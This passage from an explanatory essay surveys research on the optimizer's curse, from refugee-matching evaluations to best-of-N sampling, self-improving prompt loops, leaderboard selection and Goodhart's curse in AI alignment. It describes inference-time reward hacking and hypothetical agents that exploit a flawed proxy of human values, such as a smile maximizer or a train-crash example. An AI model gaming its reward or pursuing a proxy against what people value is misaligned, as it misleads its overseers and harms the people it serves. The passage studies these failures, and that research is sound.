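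Other researchers limit the search. *Back on Track* (2026) samples only plans close to what an existing policy would do, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model without eliminating it. The program also carries out only the first part of each plan before checking the real state again. *CriticJEPA* (2026) improves control by changing how a program generates and judges plans, without changing the world model. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a certificate. It takes the model's predicted gain over always choosing one fixed action, subtracts an allowance for the model's errors and for gaps in the data, and checks that no fixed action would probably do better by more than a small margin. The certificate's reliability depends on how accurately that allowance estimates the error.

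*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general proof suggesting that no imperfect model is completely safe. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world. If the program can adjust its policy freely in small steps, any model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as the real world does will reverse some pair, except in trivial cases where every policy is equally good. But the reversed policies may differ only slightly, and the planner may never choose between them. The paper therefore defines a weaker kind of exploitation that tolerates small errors, and calculates how far ahead a program can plan while avoiding it.

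### Gains that exist only in the model

When a robot follows a bad plan and drops a cube, the model's error becomes obvious. But researchers who propose a new policy for a company or a government usually can't run it, so they need to use records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under different ones.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, examines how published studies calculate the gain from policies chosen with a model. A search of the journal Management Science for 2015 to 2024 produced 875 papers. The three researchers used GPT-5.2 to narrow these down to 111, which they read in full. They found 55 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimize a decision and reported a gain from the new policy. Of these, 53 calculated the gain with a predictive model, and 35 of those 53 used the same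 model that had chosen the policy.

Many offered no defense of this. Of the 53 papers, 25 pointed to the model's accuracy, 19 to the stability of its results, and 7 to its calibration. Four trained a second model on separate data to evaluate the policy. According to Bastani and her colleagues, none of these defenses is enough.

#### A refugee-matching problem with nothing to gain

They demonstrated this in a simulation of refugee resettlement. Agencies place refugees in different cities, and some refugees may do better in one city than in another. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in every city and choosing the placements with the highest predicted total employment. Published estimates of the gain in employment from such matching ranged from 22% to 75%.

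The simulation had 43 locations and imitated the data Bansak's group had used. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one that depended only on the refugee and one that depended only on the location. Every location was filled to capacity. Moving a refugee to a better location therefore meant moving someone else to a worse one, and the expected number of jobs was the same for every possible matching.

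The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model that Bansak's group had used, the method estimated a gain of around 60%. Two other types of model produced smaller gains that were also false, though they did worse than the boosted trees in some other versions of the simulation. Retraining the models on random resamples of the same data reduced the false gain from the boosted trees but left much of it, and didn't reduce the false gain from one of the other types at all.

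#### Why the usual safeguards fail

An example from the paper shows how an accurate model can be completely wrong about the option it ranks highest. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, from 0 at no dose to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to 0 at the maximum. Researchers assign doses at random, collect unlimited data and fit a straight line through the origin. The line explains 96% of the variation in the benefit, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is 0.

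The safeguards fail here for different reasons. The model is accurate on average, but the optimizer picks a dose from the 1% of the range where the line is far off. Random assignment makes the data a fair sample of all doses, but a straight line still can't fit a curved relationship. Sample splitting removes errors that come from chance, but a second dataset would produce the same line and the same mistake.

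A more flexible model avoids this misspecification, but it usually needs regularization, a form of shrinkage that stops it from fitting noise. The paper's other example shows that regularization can cause the same problem. Nearly all past refugees went to city B, and the rest went to city A. In either city, a refugee's outcome is 10 times a score x. To allow the effect of x to differ between cities, the model has one coefficient for its effect in both cities and another for an additional effect in B.

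The data from B show that the two coefficients add up to 10, but only data from the few refugees in A could show how much each contributes. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, sets both to 5. For someone with a score of −2, the model then correctly predicts −20 in B but wrongly predicts −10 in A. Everyone with a negative score is therefore sent to A, for an estimated average gain of about 2, when the true gain is zero. This happens even though the model family includes the truth, the fitted model's predictions are accurate for nearly everyone in the data, and an independent sample gives almost the same result.

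Most methods for correcting the optimizer's curse in such studies, including the one by Iyengar and colleagues, assume that the underlying predictions contain only random error. Bastani and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating policies without a predictive model if possible. If past placements were random, researchers can use inverse probability weighting, in which they count only the refugees who happened to be sent to the city that the new policy recommends, and give more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The estimate is unbiased, but it uses very few people. With 43 cities of equal size, only about 23 refugees in 1,000 would match. The problem is worst for medium-sized datasets, which are large enough to train a convincing model but too small to check its recommendations.

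The simulation shows that the method yields large estimated gains whether or not the gains are real. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show real refugee matching is useless.

### What happened with real refugees

Bastani and her colleagues had sent their criticism to Bansak's group before publishing it. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) then re-evaluated the exact placements from the 2018 study. Of the refugees in those data, 33.7% had found work.

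| Method of evaluation | Estimated gain, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model, as in 2018 | 13.2 | none given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Model, corrected with real outcomes | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| The same, with weights from the actual matches in each city | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The corrected versions start from the model's predictions and adjust them by the model's errors for refugees who were already in the recommended city. With newer data and a different model, the predicted gain was 8.4 points and the corrected gain was 8.5, but weighting alone gave only 4.3.

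Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive their original results. The new estimates make it unlikely that the whole gain was false, as the gain in the simulation was. But the intervals are wide enough that the true gain could be half the original figure, so the bias could still be substantial.

They suggest that their models may have escaped the curse because regularization pulls high predictions down. Their newer model is also Bayesian, so if its prior is reasonable, its predictions should be right on average, even for selected placements. Regularization caused the false gain in the example with two cities, but this is consistent with the Bayesian claim, which averages over all the possibilities in the prior. Ridge regression is equivalent to using a prior, and in the example that prior treats two possibilities as equally likely: the score matters equally in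 both cities, or it matters only in B. For people with negative scores, the prediction for A is too high in the first case and too low by the same amount in the second. These errors cancel on average, but the example assumes that the first case is always true. Whether a regularized model exaggerates the gains from matching therefore depends on whether cities differ as much as the model assumes in which refugees they suit.

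*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, from about 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland between 2020 and 2023. The algorithm recommended a canton for a random half of the cases, and the other half received a recommendation drawn without employment predictions. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation a case had received. Over the first three years, the control group worked in 22.3% of months, and the algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). For those placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, the gain was 3.9 points.

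The matching therefore helped, but by less than the 2018 study had predicted. That study, which also used Swiss data, estimated that better placement would raise third-year employment by 11 points. The closest figure from the trial is 4.6 points. The optimizer's curse could explain part of the gap, but so could several differences between the study and the trial. The trial had to keep nationalities evenly spread across cantons, which ruled out many promising matches. It also had to place each case before the next one arrived, and its model had less information about each refugee.

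Comparing the gain the model predicted for the placements actually made in the trial with the gain that followed avoids most of these differences. For the 2022 and 2023 placements, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points, slightly less than the measured 3.9. It also predicted a gain for the 2020 and 2021 placements, but the trial showed no clear effect. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, which had changed the job market since the model's original training data were collected.

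## Language models that choose among their own outputs and revisions

A language model can also choose among options that it wrote itself. In best-of-N sampling, it writes N answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls this perhaps the most widely used way to align a model's answers with what people want without retraining the model. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. For questions with right and wrong answers, the scorer may be a verifier, which estimates whether an answer is correct.

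### How much of a higher score is real

If true quality and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of the best-scoring answer's lead over the average answer would be real, as in the earlier examples. That share is four fifths when the errors are half as large as the real differences in quality. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers would then score, on average, 3.62 standard deviations of quality above the mean, while its true quality would be 2.90 above. Under these assumptions, writing more answers never makes the chosen one worse on average.

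Real reward models don't behave this well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as N grows. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true values. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices and used these to select answers.

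The gold score first rose with N and later fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here R is the true gain over a single answer, and d measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

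The formula implies that the gain declines slowly after its peak. If the gain peaks at 100 answers, selecting from 10 achieves 86% of the largest gain, and selecting from 10,000 still achieves 74%. The gain would disappear only at about 5 million answers. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold scores. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection, but the gap between its answers' predicted and gold scores was almost the same as for a smaller model.

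Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers an explanation that applies to questions with right and wrong answers. When N is large, only the highest-scoring answers matter, so the result depends on whether more of them are right or wrong.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Their scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers have a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 2, because some are obvious nonsense and a few are very persuasive. If all the scores are normally distributed, this is how often the top-scoring answer is right:

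| Number of answers, N | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

The reward model is informative because right answers score higher on average, but with 100 answers the user would do better to pick one at random than to take the highest-scoring one. The persuasive wrong answers get the top scores for the same reason that novel projects did. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as this pattern, in which true quality falls beyond some point while the score keeps rising.

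### How many answers are worth writing

The best N depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the earlier experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached at any N.

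This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In a simplified model where the comparisons say nothing about any other answer, selection can't do better than finding the best of those 2M, so the √(2 ln n) bound applies again. If only a share p of the answers is relevant to a given question, the true gain, in standard deviations of quality, is at most

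√(2 × min{d², ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term limits the improvement available from N answers, and the second limits how much information the reward model can have about them. Once the second term is smaller than the first, generating more answers doesn't raise the bound. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second term by only 37%.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N by its win rate, which is how often the chosen answer would beat another in a direct comparison. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this standard under mild conditions when N is well chosen. Reward hacking can still occur, so they also propose a variant that provably avoids it.

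Other corrections change the selection rule or the scores:

- Soft best-of-N picks an answer at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, so a badly overrated answer doesn't always win.
- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical answers, which is the pessimism used in offline reinforcement learning. This works only if the answers that the reward model overrates look atypical. The bad plans in the world-model experiments often didn't.
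- The tail-competition paper estimates from the scores alone when to stop adding answers. Its method assumes that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and it may fail if wrong answers score higher on average.
- *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reduces the errors themselves. The verifier uses a finer scale, scores each answer several times and judges separate criteria, and this improved best-of-N selection. Repeated scoring averages out random errors, but a persuasive wrong answer may fool the same verifier every time.

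### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Some systems use the winner of one round as the starting point for the next, unlike best-of-N selection, which starts afresh with each question. They propose a change to their own instructions, tools or code, test it on a small set of tasks, and keep it if the score improves.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied this process with language models from the Qwen family. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Every generation used the same selection set. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

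The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main study, which had eight runs for each combination of setting and rule. The mistakes they showed the model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the scoring.

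#### The selection model

Let Δ_k be the true change in accuracy from rewrite k. In Hu and Tang's model, its measured gain is

Δ_k + c + η_k

The error c is common to all the rewrites, because the program compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. If those items happen to be unusually hard for the current instruction, every rewrite looks better than it is. The error η_k belongs to rewrite k alone. If everything is normally distributed and the items are fresh, c averages zero, and the earlier formula for options with varying true values applies. For the best-looking of four rewrites, the expected overestimate is

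1.03 × σ_η² / √(s² + σ_η²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true changes and σ_η is that of the individual errors. Suppose s is 5 percentage points. With 16 items, σ_η might be 5.6 points, which gives an overestimate of 4.3 points. With 256 items, σ_η would be 1.4 and the overestimate only 0.4.

Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite is really 8 points worse than the current instruction, and its measured gain has an error with a standard deviation of 8. It looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and then it looks about 4 points better on average.

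Most rewrites made the instruction worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC, but in later generations only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction.

The model predicted the average overestimate well for rewrites accepted in the first generation. With 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. With 64 items, it predicted 3.8 and the observed average was 3.2. Errors were large in some individual settings. On Banking77, for example, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed average was 12.9, though that figure comes from only four accepted rewrites.

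#### What the runs reported and what they gained

The table compares selection sets of 16 and 256 items under the simplest rule, which is to keep every apparent improvement. "Excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and "gain" is its improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 256 items |
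|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. The larger set also led to clearly better instructions on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and on Banking77 the instructions' accuracy hardly changed with either set.

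The false gains are easiest to see when little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang restarted the process with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction that it had written in an earlier run. Over eight runs with 16 items, it reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. (The researchers added the last four runs after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.)

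They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program that improves a model's instructions by having another model reflect on its mistakes. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate programs and returns the one with the best score on a validation set. Restarted from its own best program, it gave these results:

| Task | Validation items | Programs in the pool | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
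| TREC | 16 | 114 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| TREC | 256 | 11 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 80 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The small validation set made GEPA's progress reports nearly useless, but it didn't make the final programs worse. Testing each program on fewer examples let GEPA try about ten times as many programs, which made up for the noisier choice. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so these figures don't imply that their published gains are inflated.

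With MIPROv2, another optimizer, the two arms chose from nearly the same proposed instructions, so the small set had no such advantage. MIPROv2 gained 5.8 points on TREC with 16 items and 11.4 with 256.

#### Why a stricter rule didn't help

The obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a rewrite. Hu and Tang tested a Bayesian rule that shrinks the measured gains toward the average effect of a rewrite, which they estimated from earlier pilot runs. It accepts the best rewrite only if its corrected gain is still positive. If the errors are independent, the measured gain must exceed

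−μ × e²/s²

where μ is the average true change and e is the standard deviation of a measured gain's total error. If the average rewrite makes accuracy 5 points worse, s is 5 and e is 7.9, the threshold is 12.5 points. With 16 items, a rewrite would have to answer at least three more items correctly than the current instruction.

The Bayesian rule worked for single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, it raised accuracy by 0.28 points per decision on average, while keeping every apparent improvement lowered accuracy by 0.47. The Bayesian rule did better mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Over whole runs, however, it finished 2.1 points behind the simple rule on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead.

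The likely explanation is what the researchers call lock-in. Suppose an instruction that gives the right answer 50% of the time gets 10 of the 16 selection items right through luck, a score of 62.5%. A later rewrite that is right 55% of the time will probably score below 62.5% on those items, so even the simple rule rejects it. The lucky instruction's inflated score acts as a threshold for every later rewrite. The simple rule therefore rejects many harmful changes, so the Bayesian threshold adds less, but it can also reject real improvements in the first few generations.

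Several results fit this account. With 16 items, rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were overestimated by 5.2 points, about half of the 9.7 that the model predicts for fresh items. In a small test on TREC, with three runs and 64 items, the researchers removed the lock-in by drawing a new selection set for every generation. The simple rule then accepted twice as many rewrites, and the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with a fixed set. But the main study didn't separate lock-in from other causes, and the pilot data may have been a poor guide in some settings. The Bayesian rule did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

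Two other strict rules did no better. One chose a rewrite using half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half. It scored 1.6 points below the simple rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The other, a conventional significance test, rejected so many rewrites that with 16 items it lost most of the available gain on TREC.

#### What 64 unused items can do

Researchers can report results more accurately without changing the selection rule. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items that the program never used for selection, and scored only the starting and current instructions on them. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a run with 16 selection items uses for selection.

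| How the gain was estimated, 16 selection items | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Same score, with each step shrunk | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, in percentage points. Shrinkage removed the bias only on average. It corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks, because it can't account for the error that all the rewrites share. Testing on the unused items fixes this, but the typical error is still 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. Measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items.

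The study covers only written instructions and tasks with automatic scoring, and the largest model that proposed changes had 27 billion parameters. Systems that rewrite their own code or act over many steps could behave differently. Their results often vary between attempts, which adds measurement error and should make the overestimates larger. Stronger models may propose better changes, although larger models' later rewrites were still mostly harmful in these tests.

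### Selection in public benchmarks

AI companies also choose among versions of their models before releasing one. In 2025, many of them used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

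Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered to measure the effect, received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The first gap is well within the margin of error of about 20 points for each copy. If that is a 95% margin, the rating errors have a standard deviation of about 11, and the best of 27 equally good versions would be overrated by about 21 points. When the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one also produces a better model, so rating error explains only part of its lead. The paper's simulations leave the size of the total advantage unclear, because the paper cites a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

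#### Correcting scores after a search for prompts

Even when a company tests only one model, it may search for the prompt that gets the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. After the search, SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in half. It uses one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other half to score the prompts, then averages the results.

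Tests of SIREN used 11 models and mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

That comparison overstates the optimizer's curse. The reference value assumes that the company spreads its use over the shortlist and only slightly favors the better prompts. With the study's settings, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52%, against 48% for one that scores 30%. Part of the 1 to 3 points is therefore the winning prompt's real advantage over the others, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes this advantage with the curse. They also tested a method that always chose the top prompt but scored it on questions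 that weren't used to choose it. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the uncorrected ones, and this gap is probably closer to the size of the curse here.

#### Why tuning on the test set can be nearly harmless

Machine learning textbooks forbid tuning a model on the data used to report its accuracy. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to find out how much harm this does. They used two image or signal benchmarks and three language benchmarks, and ran 30 trials for each of eight model types on each benchmark. In each trial, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data.

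Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The increase was 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a set of simple signals, and MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a new set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, models chosen either way did about equally well, so the extra accuracy was not real. Choosing on the test set hardly changed the ranking of the eight types of model. On two of the five benchmarks, one pair of adjacent types with nearly equal accuracy swapped places, and on the other three the order stayed the same.

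These small effects are consistent with the excess of 13 to 20 points in the self-improvement runs, because the standard errors were very different. The standard error is 12.5 points for a model that is right half the time on 16 items, but about 0.24 points for one that is right 94% of the time on 10,000 items. When the self-improvement runs used 256 items, their excess was also only 1 to 5 points.

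Large true differences between the options also reduce the overestimate. A bad learning rate can ruin a model, so one combination of settings often scores clearly best on any data. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 trials, the same combination or an equally accurate one scored best on both the test and validation data, so there was no inflation. Fregonara and colleagues add that models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't affect which model scores best.

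They also tried only 30 combinations, chosen at random without regard to earlier results. A test with 100 combinations gave similar results, but the researchers warn that a search that learns from its earlier scores could inflate scores more. GEPA is such a search, and its pool held 114 programs when it overstated its gain on TREC by 23 points.

The rankings survived because every type of model got the same number of tries and gained a similar amount from them. Tuning one model on the test set and its rival on validation data gives the first model an unfair advantage. Chatbot Arena's ratings had the same problem when one company could choose from 27 versions and another entered only one.

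## Optimizing an imperfect estimate of human values

A company that doubts a benchmark score can test its model on fresh questions with known answers, but there is no such set of answers for what people value. A developer who wants an AI system to act on human values has to give it a proxy, such as a written rule or a reward model trained on people's choices, and the proxy will be wrong about some options. Some AI safety researchers argue that a capable enough system would find and choose those options, possibly with disastrous results. Their argument starts from the optimizer's curse but needs an extra premise.

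### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone starts to use it "for control purposes." For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write longer programs and made line counts a worse measure of their productivity. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail:

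- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches options so unusual that the old relationship between proxy and true value no longer holds.
- **Causal:** acting on the proxy changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

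The optimizer's curse is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. The extremal form arises mainly because the proxy comes from a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the world works differently at the extremes. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.

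### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Let U be the proxy and μ the true value of an option by human standards. On Arbital, he argues that an agent that maximizes U will in effect seek out options for which U exceeds μ. This happens even if the agent isn't malicious and doesn't know μ, because overrated options are unusually common among those with a high U.

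The argument has four premises:

1. U is wrong about some options.
2. For some of them, U is much too high.
3. The agent searches widely enough to find these.
4. It chooses the option with the highest U.

If all four premises are true, the chosen option is probably worth less than its score. Hardly anyone would deny the first, and the third becomes more plausible as agents become more capable. Yudkowsky compares AI alignment to rocket engineering, where enormous pressures break parts that would hold up elsewhere.

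None of this says how good or bad the chosen option is. Let c be the chosen option and k the truly best one. Since U_c is at least as high as U_k,

U_c − μ_c ≥ (U_k − μ_k) + (μ_k − μ_c)

The left side is the amount by which U overrates the chosen option. The right side is U's error about the best option plus the regret. If U doesn't underrate the best option, a large regret means that U overrates the chosen option by at least as much. But, as in earlier examples, a badly overrated option can still be the best one available. Concluding that the outcome is disastrous requires a fifth premise, that the chosen option's true value is low and not just lower than its score.

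### When maximizing the proxy is still the best policy

Scott Garrabrant pointed out a case that satisfies the first four premises but not the fifth. Suppose U and μ are jointly normal, with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. An option with a score of u is worth 0.5u on average. The best-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of 3.24 and an average true value of 1.62. For 10 billion options, these figures rise to 6.45 and 3.2. A wider search increases both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen option, and no other way of choosing by U does better on average.

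A small change to the example removes this reassurance. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, but no option can have U² + μ² above 9.

| Score U | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 1.28 |
| 2.9 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0 |

For ordinary options, the proxy works as well as before. Above a score of about 2.1, the limit on what is possible matters more than the correlation, and the option with the highest possible score is worth no more than a random one. Heavy-tailed errors can have a similar effect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls it "weak Goodhart" when optimization becomes useless, and "strong Goodhart" when further optimization lowers the expected true value.

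The result can also be worse than a random choice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score increases with acceptability but also with a spurious feature that C has a lot of. Across the model's normal answers, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88, so a developer who checked a sample would probably be satisfied. A random answer has an average acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raises this to 0.84, but choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.47, because C is usually among them and always scores highest when it is.

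### How often the top-scoring option is a bad one

Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out exactly when Goodhart's curse occurs. He finds one possible clue in the example of an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. A world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than ours, but the AI could make vastly more by filling the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The highest smile count therefore involves no happiness at all, even though happiness does raise the count.

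#### Proxies that pass a test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether developers could exclude disastrous proxies by requiring them to agree closely with human values. One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which an agent can leave in four states:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
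| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is wrong about a single state, and it will choose that state. With 20 switches there are over a million states, so a test would have to guarantee an error rate below one in a million to exclude such a proxy. (This assumes that people consider no state perfect. If they do consider some states perfect, the test can be less strict.)

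If the states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy short of perfection the test requires, some proxy passes it and still leads a sufficiently strong optimizer to the worst possible state. They construct this proxy by adding a very thin spike to the score at that state. They concede that the proxy isn't very natural, and that they have shown only that disastrous proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces.

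The last result involves a less contrived mistake. A restaurant's agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as the owners do, but trades them off differently. It might serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer unhappy. More generally, for any state in which nothing people value can increase without something else they value decreasing, some proxy that rewards all the right things will rank that state first. This is true even of the state people like least among them, so the possible harm depends on how bad such states can be.

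#### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes further and gives conditions under which a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an enormous amount of information. The paper assumes that incompetence is harmless but that competently pursuing a random goal is terrible. For example, a robot that sends random commands to its joints just falls over, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve that goal.

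Their lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about human values, in bits, is

(1/p) × D, where D = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))

Here s is the lowest value that counts as safe, and b is slightly above the average value that results from pursuing a random goal. The probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the situations it might face, is p. D roughly measures the information needed to identify a safe outcome. Since that outcome will probably be unattainable, the proxy must also identify fallbacks, for a total of about 1/p outcomes.

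If s is 0.5 and both b and p are one in a million, D is about 9 bits and the total is about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which would be easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues argue that real cases are far harder. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole record of what happens afterward, which might take terabytes to specify, and the agent might need millions or billions of fallbacks.

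The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is terrible reveals nothing about the others. The bound keeps the same form in an extension where the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Human values probably have more structure than that. Suffering is bad in nearly every kind of situation, for example, and an agent that learned this would know something about outcomes in every group.

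### Errors about facts and errors in the target

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so it might seem that it would also correct its mistakes about human values. Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes the agent's estimate U from the formal target T that its developers told it to pursue, in the hope that T means μ. The total error is then

U − μ = (U − T) + (T − μ)

The difference U − T is a factual error, and the agent has a reason to correct it because overestimating how well a medicine works, for example, makes it do worse by its own target. The difference T − μ is an error in the target itself, which the agent has no reason to correct because it judges every option by T. A more capable agent therefore makes smaller factual errors but finds more options for which T exceeds μ.

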